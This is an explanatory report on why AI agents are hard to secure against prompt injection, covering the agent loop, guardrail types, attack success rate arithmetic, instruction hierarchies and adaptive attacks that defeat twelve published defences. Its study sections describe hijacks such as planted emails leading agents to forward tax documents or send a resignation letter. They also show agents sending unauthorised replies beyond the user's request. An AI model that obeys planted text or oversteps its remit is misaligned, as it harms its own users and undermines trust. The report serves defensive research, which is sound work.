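# Why AI agents are hard to secure, and whether the threat grows as they become more complex

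## What are AI agents, guardrails and hijacking?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out with a tool, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Agents now write code, browse the web, make bookings and manage inboxes. These tasks require them to read text that strangers can write, and they act with the permissions of whoever set them to work. An attacker can therefore try to redirect an agent by planting text in a web page, email or file. If the agent then pursues the attacker's goal instead of its user's, it has been hijacked. A guardrail is any measure, inside or outside the model, that helps keep an agent within permitted behaviour.

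The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an association of AI developers, defines one as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives a more mechanical definition in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning: software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (by calling a function, for instance) and returns the result to the model as part of the next prompt. NIST's definition is better for security purposes because it shows where other people's text reaches the model.

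### The agent loop

A user might ask an agent that manages email to summarize the day's unread messages, one of which comes from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives this hypothetical example. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, had already warned of attacks on assistants that read emails, access personal data and send mail.

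*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an email agent goes through the same stages. The loop begins with the harness, the software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. The harness assembles one long text, the prompt, from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool (say, one each for listing, searching and sending messages) and the user's request. In Codex, each item in the initial prompt also has a role, which signals how much weight the model should give it. From most weight to least, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

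The model reads the prompt and produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is text that names a tool and gives the arguments to run it with. To check the mailbox, the model only outputs a request to list the unread messages. The harness executes the request and appends the result to the prompt, so the stranger's words are now in the same text as the user's instructions. The harness then queries the model again with the longer prompt.

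If all goes well, the model's next output is a summary. But current models do not reliably separate instructions from data, and if the model treats the planted sentence as an instruction, its next tool call will search the mailbox for tax documents. The harness runs the search and appends the results. The model then outputs a call to the sending tool, with the stranger's address as the recipient. Each call is well formed and uses a tool that the user granted, so nothing has broken in the ordinary sense, and the whole sequence looks to the mail server like the user's own activity.

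The turn ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, and that message may well be a decent summary of the day's mail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that users tend to look only at this final response and seldom at the log of tool calls behind it. In one of the paper's test scenarios, a spoofed marketing email leads an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline without any sign that something went wrong. The harness also sends the conversation history along with the user's next request, so the planted text can stay in the prompt until the harness condenses the history.

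Hijacking has worked in laboratory tests. OpenAI built an automated attacker that placed a malicious email in a test inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

### Who attacks whom

The email case is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads while working for someone else. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types instructions meant to override the developer's. NIST distinguishes the two by who the attacker is and what access they have. A direct attacker must be able to query the model, while an indirect attacker only needs to control some resource that the model will read. For an email agent, knowing the email address is enough. The person harmed by an indirect attack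 is often the agent's own user.

Strictly speaking, hijacking is one possible outcome of an injection attack. Many injections fail, and some have a different effect, such as making the agent useless by giving it an endless task. Usage varies, however, and *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses "agent hijacking" for the attack itself, whether or not it works.

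Jailbreaking is different from hijacking, although the techniques overlap. In NIST's taxonomy, a jailbreak is a direct attack that aims to get round the restrictions on a model's output, typically so that the model will answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A hijacker may instead want an email agent to do part of its normal job, such as forwarding a document, and the action is wrong only because of who ordered it. A model could therefore refuse every harmful request in a safety test and still send off the tax documents on a hijacker's orders.

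Criminal use of agents isn't hijacking either. When a fraudster has an agent write and send scam emails, the agent is doing what its user wants. The Frontier Model Forum separates such cases from agent security, and Anthropic tested malicious use of agents separately from robustness to prompt injection in its 2026 safety evaluations of the model Claude Opus 5.

An agent can also cause harm by mistake. Suppose the user asks the email agent to send the tax documents to an accountant called Martin, and the agent picks the wrong Martin. The documents go to the wrong person, as they would in a theft, but without an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many of the same safeguards may help in both cases, which seems right, since a rule against mailing unfamiliar addresses would stop both. But an attacker can make an error happen more often. If an agent makes a mistake by accident in roughly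 one of every thousand tasks, an attacker who finds the input that causes it can send that input every day.

### Three kinds of guardrail

Guardrails against hijacking differ mainly in where they act in the loop and whether they depend on the model's judgement. One approach is to train the model to resist, which works inside the model when it picks its next tool call. Some developers train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives the developer's and user's instructions priority over anything in a retrieved document. Others train against live attacks. OpenAI's automated attacker drafts an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads a trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the draft before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that succeeded. A related approach that takes fewer resources is for the harness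 to mark outside text as untrusted, which also leaves the decision to the model. In the email example, the model reads the stranger's instruction and, if the training works, ignores it.

Detectors are separate checks that estimate whether a text or an action is malicious. A detector can screen the stranger's message before it enters the prompt or examine the model's output before the harness acts on it, and some detectors examine the model's internal activations. Any detector can make mistakes, either passing an attack or blocking a legitimate message. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that input filters usually miss the more developed attacks, which read like routine office correspondence. It compares catching them to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

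A deterministic control is a rule in ordinary code that applies whatever the model outputs. It usually runs between the tool call and its execution. For example, the email agent's sending tool might accept only recipients on an approved list. Even if the planted text completely hijacked the model, the tool would not send the documents to anyone off the list. The rule reduces utility, meaning how well the agent still does its legitimate work, because the agent can't answer a new client either. It also protects only against the actions it covers, so a list of approved recipients would not stop the agent from marking a user's deadline reminder as read. Bolin points out a similar gap in Codex, whose sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach) covers the agent's own command-line tool but not the external tools that users connect, which have to enforce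 their own limits.

Real products mix the three. OpenAI designed its browser agent to ask for confirmation before it sends an email or completes a purchase. If code enforces the pause, that step is deterministic, but a person still decides whether to approve the action and may click through without reading.

### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually measure a guardrail's strength by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. This definition doesn't specify what counts as one attack, and different choices can change the rate severalfold.

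In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the success rate depends heavily on what is counted. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is 3.2% per attempt, which is how the organisers calculate it, and 12.8% per submission. Counted by model, it is 100%, because every model was successfully attacked at least once. The per-attempt rate comes closest to the odds that a single try will succeed, though it counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure. The per-model rate shows whether any model resisted every attack.

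Other tests count by scenario. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. It pairs each legitimate user task with each attacker's goal in the same setting. Its 97 user tasks yield 629 pairs, and the attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The developers sometimes try several attacks on each pair and count a success if any of them works, which can raise the rate but not lower it. They also report how many user tasks the agent completes with and without attacks. These figures are needed alongside the success rate because an agent that refused to open any email would have a perfect security score but fail tasks that require reading it.

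Repetition matters most of all. Let p be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The probability of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate a 98% chance for 392 attempts. They chose that number because of a published comparison that gave one jailbreaking method a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request and the 31% from a single response, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is better. In their own experiment, they put plain requests, without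 any jailbreak, to an older open model 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests.

The formula doesn't work with an average success rate, because p differs from task to task. CAISI tested an agent running on a 2024 model against five malicious tasks and found an average success rate of 57% on one attempt, which rose to 80% when it repeated each attack 25 times. With p at 57%, the formula predicts near certainty after 25 attempts. If, to use invented numbers, four of the tasks succeeded 71% of the time and the fifth never did, the average would be 57% on one attempt and would never exceed 80%, however long the attacker continued. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds generally. The chance of failure on any single target shrinks exponentially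 with repeated attempts, but the average over many targets can improve far more slowly because a few of them are very hard.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives a formula for the slower decline. If the values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of targets still unbroken after N attempts falls roughly as N^(−α). A small α means that many targets are very hard to break. With α at 0.5, an attacker needs a hundred times as many attempts to cut the number of unbroken targets to a tenth.

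This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, so the attacker learns nothing from failure. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies each failed email and rewrites the next one, so p may rise with every try. If the mail provider blocks the sender after the third message, k stays at three.

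## Why do agents confuse instructions with data?

Every attempt an attacker makes relies on the same weakness. The model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one text, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. The whole prompt is a single sequence of tokens, and the harness puts special markers around each part to label its role. A stranger normally can't forge these markers, because the harness inserts them. But the markers are also tokens, so they affect the output as every other token does, by changing which continuation is likely, and the model has learned what they mean only from examples. CAISI describes hijacking as the latest form of an old security problem, which arises when a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions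 from outside data.

The best-known earlier form of this problem is SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases. A carelessly written website might paste a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the name field can get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database then treats the text as a value to store or look up, whatever it contains.

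David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, argues that prompt injection has no fix equivalent to parameterised queries, which mitigate SQL injection by keeping commands separate from values. A database handles the two differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. If a recruiter asks a model to score CVs and one candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve the application, both the request and the hidden line are text to continue from. Detectors, training and labels for outside text are all attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself lacks. David C therefore sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as properly as SQL injection.

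SQL injection took a long time to fade, even with a complete fix available. Attacks began in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of data leaks to bring about better defaults.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests a different comparison, with a "confused deputy". The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing records were lost.

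Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The company let it write statistics, the user let it write debugging output, and it had no way to specify which permission it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply one for the output file, so a user without access to the billing file could not direct output there.

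An email agent is in the compiler's position because it acts with the user's permissions while reading requests from people who have none. But Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to the agent. The compiler used its two permissions for two distinct jobs, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. When a model calls the tool for sending email, the call doesn't show whether the user's sentence or the stranger's prompted it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of hoping for a complete fix.

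In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries apply the idea to a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs show these actions as the normal work of a trusted agent, which delays detection. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

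OpenAI, which sells such agents, wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". In the same post, OpenAI was optimistic that finding and patching attacks faster will keep reducing the risk in practice. CAISI expects hijacking to remain a "persistent challenge". Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported a similar view from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that ranks software security risks. These are expert judgements, not proofs. "Fully solved" is also a strict standard, which email fraud doesn't meet even though businesses still use email.

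### Ranking the sources of instruction

Developers who can't build a boundary between instructions and data into a model can still train it to prioritize some sources over others. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an idea Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. A retrieved email arrives in the tool role, which ranks below the system, developer and user roles.

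The rule for resolving conflicts starts with every response the model could give. The system's instructions narrow these to a set of acceptable responses, the developer's narrow the set further, and so on down the order. If an instruction would leave the set empty, the model should ignore it. Let C_i be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, and B_i the set that remains acceptable once the model has taken that role into account:

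B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if any response satisfies both; otherwise B_i = B_{i−1}

This rule, read literally, doesn't block a planted instruction that is compatible with the user's request. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's mail, and one email contains an instruction to forward tax documents. The user hasn't forbidden the forwarding and the agent can do both, so the instructions don't conflict. The model has to infer that the user wouldn't want the documents sent, and it can't infer that from a ranking of sources.

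Training can still make the model much better at resisting injections. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini on tasks in which a higher-priority message sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a second model keeps revising a lower-priority message to try to get GPT-5 Mini to break it. The share of prompt injections that the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on a fixed internal set, but only from 88% to 91% on a public test, CyberSecEval 2. OpenAI also paid 127 people to attack the model on the same kinds of task as in training, revising their attempts as they went. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts per task against the trained one (an average of 52, compared with 33).

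A parameterised query works even against inputs nobody anticipated, because the database never runs the visitor's text. A learned preference holds only as far as the model generalises from its training, and some evidence suggests that models generalise from the wrong features. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise which role marker surrounds a piece of text. They used identical text for every role, so the probes could learn only the effect of the marker. They then put users' messages from real conversations inside tool markers. In four open models, the probes still gave this text a 76–88% probability of being the user's, because the way it sounded mattered more than its label.

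This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the success rate was 2% in the group where the planted command registered as least like the user's words and 70% in the group where it registered as most like them. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mainly by recognising attack patterns from training, which would explain why they score well on familiar attacks but fail on new ones. They probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may distinguish between roles better.

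If they are right, adding training examples is an unreliable remedy. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that training on more attacks had left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a bigger collection may contain unnoticed repeats of the same attack. Recognising patterns also creates a problem for users, since a model that learns to treat requests to upload files as suspicious may treat the user's own requests the same way.

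### When an agent should believe outside text

All of these efforts assume that an agent ought to keep instructions and data apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, think this is the wrong goal. Suppose an email asks an agent to process a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The difficulty is knowing whether the approval is real, not that the email contains an instruction. If the approval is real, the agent should act on it. A design that prevents outside text from influencing the agent's actions would block genuine approvals as well as forged ones.

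Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose replacing separation with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may pass a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. The theory describes each flow with five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend to any action an agent takes.

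| Parameter | What it specifies | In the refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request | An employee, or someone posing as one |
| Receiver | Who gets the result of the action | The holder of the account that is to be paid |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | The department that bears the cost |
| Information type | What data or action is involved | A payment |
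| Transmission principle | What authority permits the action | The department head's approval |

On this view, many prompt injections work by falsifying one of the parameters. Text made to look like a message from the developer falsifies the sender, and an invented approval falsifies the transmission principle. An attack can therefore succeed without containing anything that looks like a command to the model.

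Such attacks exist outside the laboratory. OpenAI describes one that outside researchers reported in 2025. It was an email that read like a routine follow-up about a restructuring and claimed the assistant was authorised to process employee data. The attack worked in 50% of tests with one specific user request.

### The email experiments

To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differ in a single clause. In one, the clause claims that the user's assistant is already authorised to reply. In the other, it makes no such claim and may say only that an automated reply would be fine.

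They ran two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails and calculated the AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen email with the claim of authority a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen email without it. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The two detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59.

The design of the emails largely explains this result. The instructions for generating them ruled out typical injection phrases and required both versions to mention the assistant, so the detectors had little to find. More importantly, the same clause would be harmless if the user really had given the authorisation, which no detector can establish from the email alone. The experiment is good evidence that such detectors lack necessary information, but weak evidence of how many real attacks they miss.

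The next two agents tested could send replies. One ran on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, and the other on SecAlign, a version of that model with extra training to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for something like a summary, the agents should have sent nothing. Llama nevertheless replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. For SecAlign, the rates were 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim therefore added only three or four percentage points, and both agents mostly failed by doing more than the user had asked, whether or not the email was deceptive.

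The two agents also faced about 4,300 injections of a more conventional kind, written by people. Neither sent anything, but when told to flag suspicious ones, SecAlign flagged only 54.6%, compared with 89.8% for Llama. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have suppressed responses to the typical form of an injection, or been designed for a simpler setting in which an agent should never act on outside text. The evidence on this training comes from one retrained version of one older model, so it doesn't show that such training backfires in general. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, did far better on emails from the same collection, sending an unauthorised reply in only one of 150 sampled scenarios (0.67%).

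Attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker could revise its emails. The attacker, a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw the agent's standing instructions, wrote an email, received feedback and tried again. For each of the 150 scenarios, it made three separate series of up to 15 emails, and the attack counted as successful if any email drew an unauthorised reply. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. Persistence explains only part of this, since the first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

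The most common strategy was to forge an earlier approval from the user. In one case that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian examine, the agent identified the original email as a prompt injection but took the forged approval for the user's own words. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 92.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. But the harm in each case was an unwanted reply, and an agent might be more careful with a bank transfer.

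### What if the agent can check?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this sort without also blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can supply a false value for any of the five parameters that would make the action appropriate if it were true. An agent that can't check the value must either accept the false claim or reject true ones along with it.

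They add that an attacker can leave the parameters unchanged and appeal to the user's interests instead. Their example is an email that asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. If this is true, confirming helps the user. The evidence for this part of the argument is weaker. When they told the attacking model to use persuasion without fabricating approvals, it rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its success rate reached 79.0% against GPT-5.2, but some of the successful emails broke the rule by claiming that the user had agreed. The client example also depends on a factual claim, that the client has been waiting, which is either true or false.

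The argument holds only if the agent can't check the claim. Suppose the company records refund approvals in an expenses system that outsiders can't write to. Only a genuine email will have a matching entry, so an agent that looks for the entry can pay the genuine request and refuse a forged one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this. They mention cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, asking the user and searching outside records as ways to settle a claim, and their formal version of the argument applies only where the agent has the same information whether the email is genuine or forged. But they reply that attackers can invent an open-ended range of claims, while each method of checking covers only some of them.

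In the experiment behind the 96.7% result, the agent had no second channel for checking whether the user had approved a reply. This is among the easier claims to check, because an agent could ask the user or search the user's sent mail. But this agent had standing instructions not to ask, and its only tool was for sending email. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a second channel would have lowered the rate.

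Checking an approval through a second channel helps only if the attacker can't control that channel. An approval found in a shared document proves nothing if the attacker can edit the document. The check also can't depend on the model becoming suspicious, because a model that mistakes a forged approval for the user's own words has no reason to look it up. Ordinary code can force the check, for instance by refusing any refund without a matching approval on record. But asking the user takes time, and no record exists for many everyday claims, such as how impatient a client is. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but even such a model would sometimes lack the evidence it needs.

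Users can reduce the ambiguity by telling the agent in advance what it may not do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested agents in 100 scenarios without an attacker. In each, the agent received an email thread containing one request the user had authorised and an unauthorised request to write to an outside contact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the unauthorised message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

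A history of ordinary requests also helped, though less evenly. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests beyond its remit when it had no history, and 7.0% after it had handled some legitimate requests. GPT-5.4's rate fell only from 36.2% to 24.5%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker who shaped the early requests could use the same effect to get the agent to accept more requests as normal.

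OpenAI compares an agent that receives claims nobody can check or rule out in advance to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the employer's systems limit how much the worker can refund.

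## Why do guardrails that pass their tests fail against determined attackers?

One way to protect an agent from claims it can't check is to limit what it can do. Most published guardrails are instead designed to stop planted text from steering the agent, and many get near-perfect scores in their developers' own tests. How much those scores mean depends on the attacker used in the test.

Developers usually test guardrails against static attacks, which are fixed texts written without regard to the defence. For example, a developer might run the injections that come with AgentDojo against an agent with and without a new guardrail, then report how far the attacks' success rate fell. Static tests take little effort to run, and other researchers can repeat them exactly, but they only show that a guardrail stops attacks somebody has already written. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises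 after each failure, is a harder test.

### Twelve defences retested

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences fall into four groups:

- Prompting defences (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) add instructions or markers to the text the model reads.
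- Training defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks.
- Detectors (Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) screen text separately.
- Secret-based checks (Data Sentinel and MELON) rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel, for instance, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection.

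Every attack followed the same loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring them, and using the best to propose more. The team ran this search in four ways. One method used the model's internal calculations to find which wording changes would help, and another trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success. A third had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts so far. In the fourth, more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

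Most of the 12 defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The table shows the results for the eight defences tested on AgentDojo. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the MetaSecAlign row, where the defence is itself a model. The adaptive column shows the share of 80 scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 automated attempts worked.

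| Defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

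On other benchmarks, the attacks defeated StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case tried. They also succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, two defenses aimed mainly at jailbreaks.

The two prompting defences in the table show that a static score can be misleading. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% came from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting was barely better than no defence, even against static attacks.

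These rates measure what a persistent attacker can eventually do, so they are a poor guide to the odds of a single attempt. When the automated search succeeded, it typically needed 13 to 110 attempts, depending on the model and defence. In the one MELON scenario that people attacked, no more than 2.4% of their submissions succeeded on any model. But of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them competed against a single run of the search.

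The results also depended on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search broke 75% of scenarios without any defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates but did not test this. They also left out designs that set the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because most of their chosen attacks could not succeed against these designs.

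### Why rewording works

A developer has to settle on a design before releasing it, and an attacker can then study it and put the same request in endless forms. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, argue that defences in all four groups check whether outside text looks or behaves like a known injection. The attacker writes that text and can change whatever the defence inspects while keeping the same goal.

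A second model used as a detector has the same weakness, because it also learned from examples. An attacker can search for text that gets past both models at once. Extra training can also make a detector worse. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, a 2025 study of Data Sentinel's detector, found that the trained detector missed more of the injections tailored to it than the same model did before training, by up to 80 percentage points.

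Defences for image classifiers have the same history. More than a decade ago, researchers found that small changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and variants of known attacks then broke one published defence after another. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images. Training on a fixed set of altered images also failed. According to Nasr and colleagues, classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers searched for new attacks throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack included in that search.

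### What has changed since

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) apply that lesson to MetaSecAlign, which two of them had helped develop. The original training used fixed injection templates. It also penalised the model for differing too much from its undefended version, even on text containing an injection, which could easily hijack that version.

The new method changes both. During training, an automated attacker makes 240 attempts to find a strong injection for each example. The model then learns to treat the injected document as the undefended model would treat the same document without the injection. If π(· | x) stands for the probabilities a model assigns to its possible responses to x, the target is:

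π_target(· | injected document) = π_undefended(· | clean document)

The researchers then retested the defence using the automated search from *The Attacker Moves Second*, with the same 80 scenarios and 800 attempts. On the open model Qwen3.6-27B, the attack succeeded in 8.8% of scenarios with the new training, 78.8% with MetaSecAlign's training and 81.3% with neither. The model remained about as useful as before. This is strong evidence that training can do much better than it did in 2025, but the method assumes the agent already knows which text to trust. It doesn't settle cases like the refund email, where the agent has to decide whether to believe an approval.

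He and colleagues retested seven of the 12 defences on two small open models and found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks than in 2025. On one model, the success rate of the best attack on each defence averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On the other, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases, since the adaptive tests used 40 cases selected as vulnerable and the static tests used 420. Their own defence trains the model to reason about whether each action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite. It kept the success rate of each of the six adaptive attacks they tried below 10%.

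A low attack success rate in an adaptive test may only mean that the attack was weak. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on another training defence, reports that an automated adaptive attack made no progress against most of the models and defences tested. The paper does not treat this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks. Results also depend on how many queries the attacker is allowed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks limited to 150 queries, but 66% at the full budget.

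### A thousand false alarms for every attack

Detectors also raise false alarms, which would be a problem even if attackers never adapted. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 documents, one of which is malicious. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. The detector will almost certainly flag the malicious document, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

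Let π be the share of documents that are malicious, d the share of attacks the detector catches, and f the share of harmless documents it flags. The number of false alarms for each true catch is:

(1 − π)f / πd = (0.99999 × 0.01) / (0.00001 × 0.99) ≈ 1,010

Even if the detector caught every attack, it would still raise about 1,000 false alarms for each one. To have no more false alarms than catches, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001%, a thousand times lower. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts how Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about detecting computer intrusions. The attack rate of one in 100,000 is only an illustration, and there would be fewer false alarms per catch if attacks were more common.

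Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold that triggers an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this trade-off for 15 detectors, using static attacks. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, including a plain confirmation of a password change. Blocking those outputs would have stopped 59.8% of tasks. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of injections. On BIPIA, a benchmark that supplied some of PIGuard's training data, it caught 95.1% at the same false-alarm rate.

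Newer detectors did much better. The best, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false-alarm rate, and at its default threshold it flagged none of 339 harmless outputs. But 339 outputs are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate near 0.001%. By a standard rule of thumb, no false alarms in n trials rules out only rates above about 3/n, which here is 0.9%. Confirming a rate of 0.001% would take about 300,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms. On a second benchmark, the same detector flagged 0.7% of harmless outputs.

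Detectors have even more trouble with harmless text that resembles an attack. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested three detectors on harmless prompts about security and similar topics, taken from public sources. No threshold gave both strong detection and a false-alarm rate below 10%. False alarms are also more likely on long documents if a detector scans them in short stretches and raises an alarm when any stretch looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document scanned in 402 stretches. If the false-alarm rate is 1% for each stretch, a harmless document of that length has a 98% chance of setting off the detector.

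If a person reviews each alarm for one minute, the first example requires about 17 hours of review for every real attack. A reviewer who has dismissed a thousand false alarms may well dismiss the real one too. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of conventional security, cites one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Blocking every flagged document automatically would remove the need for review, but users would lose legitimate work. Checking only risky actions, such as payments, should produce fewer alarms, because an agent reads documents far more often than it takes such actions.

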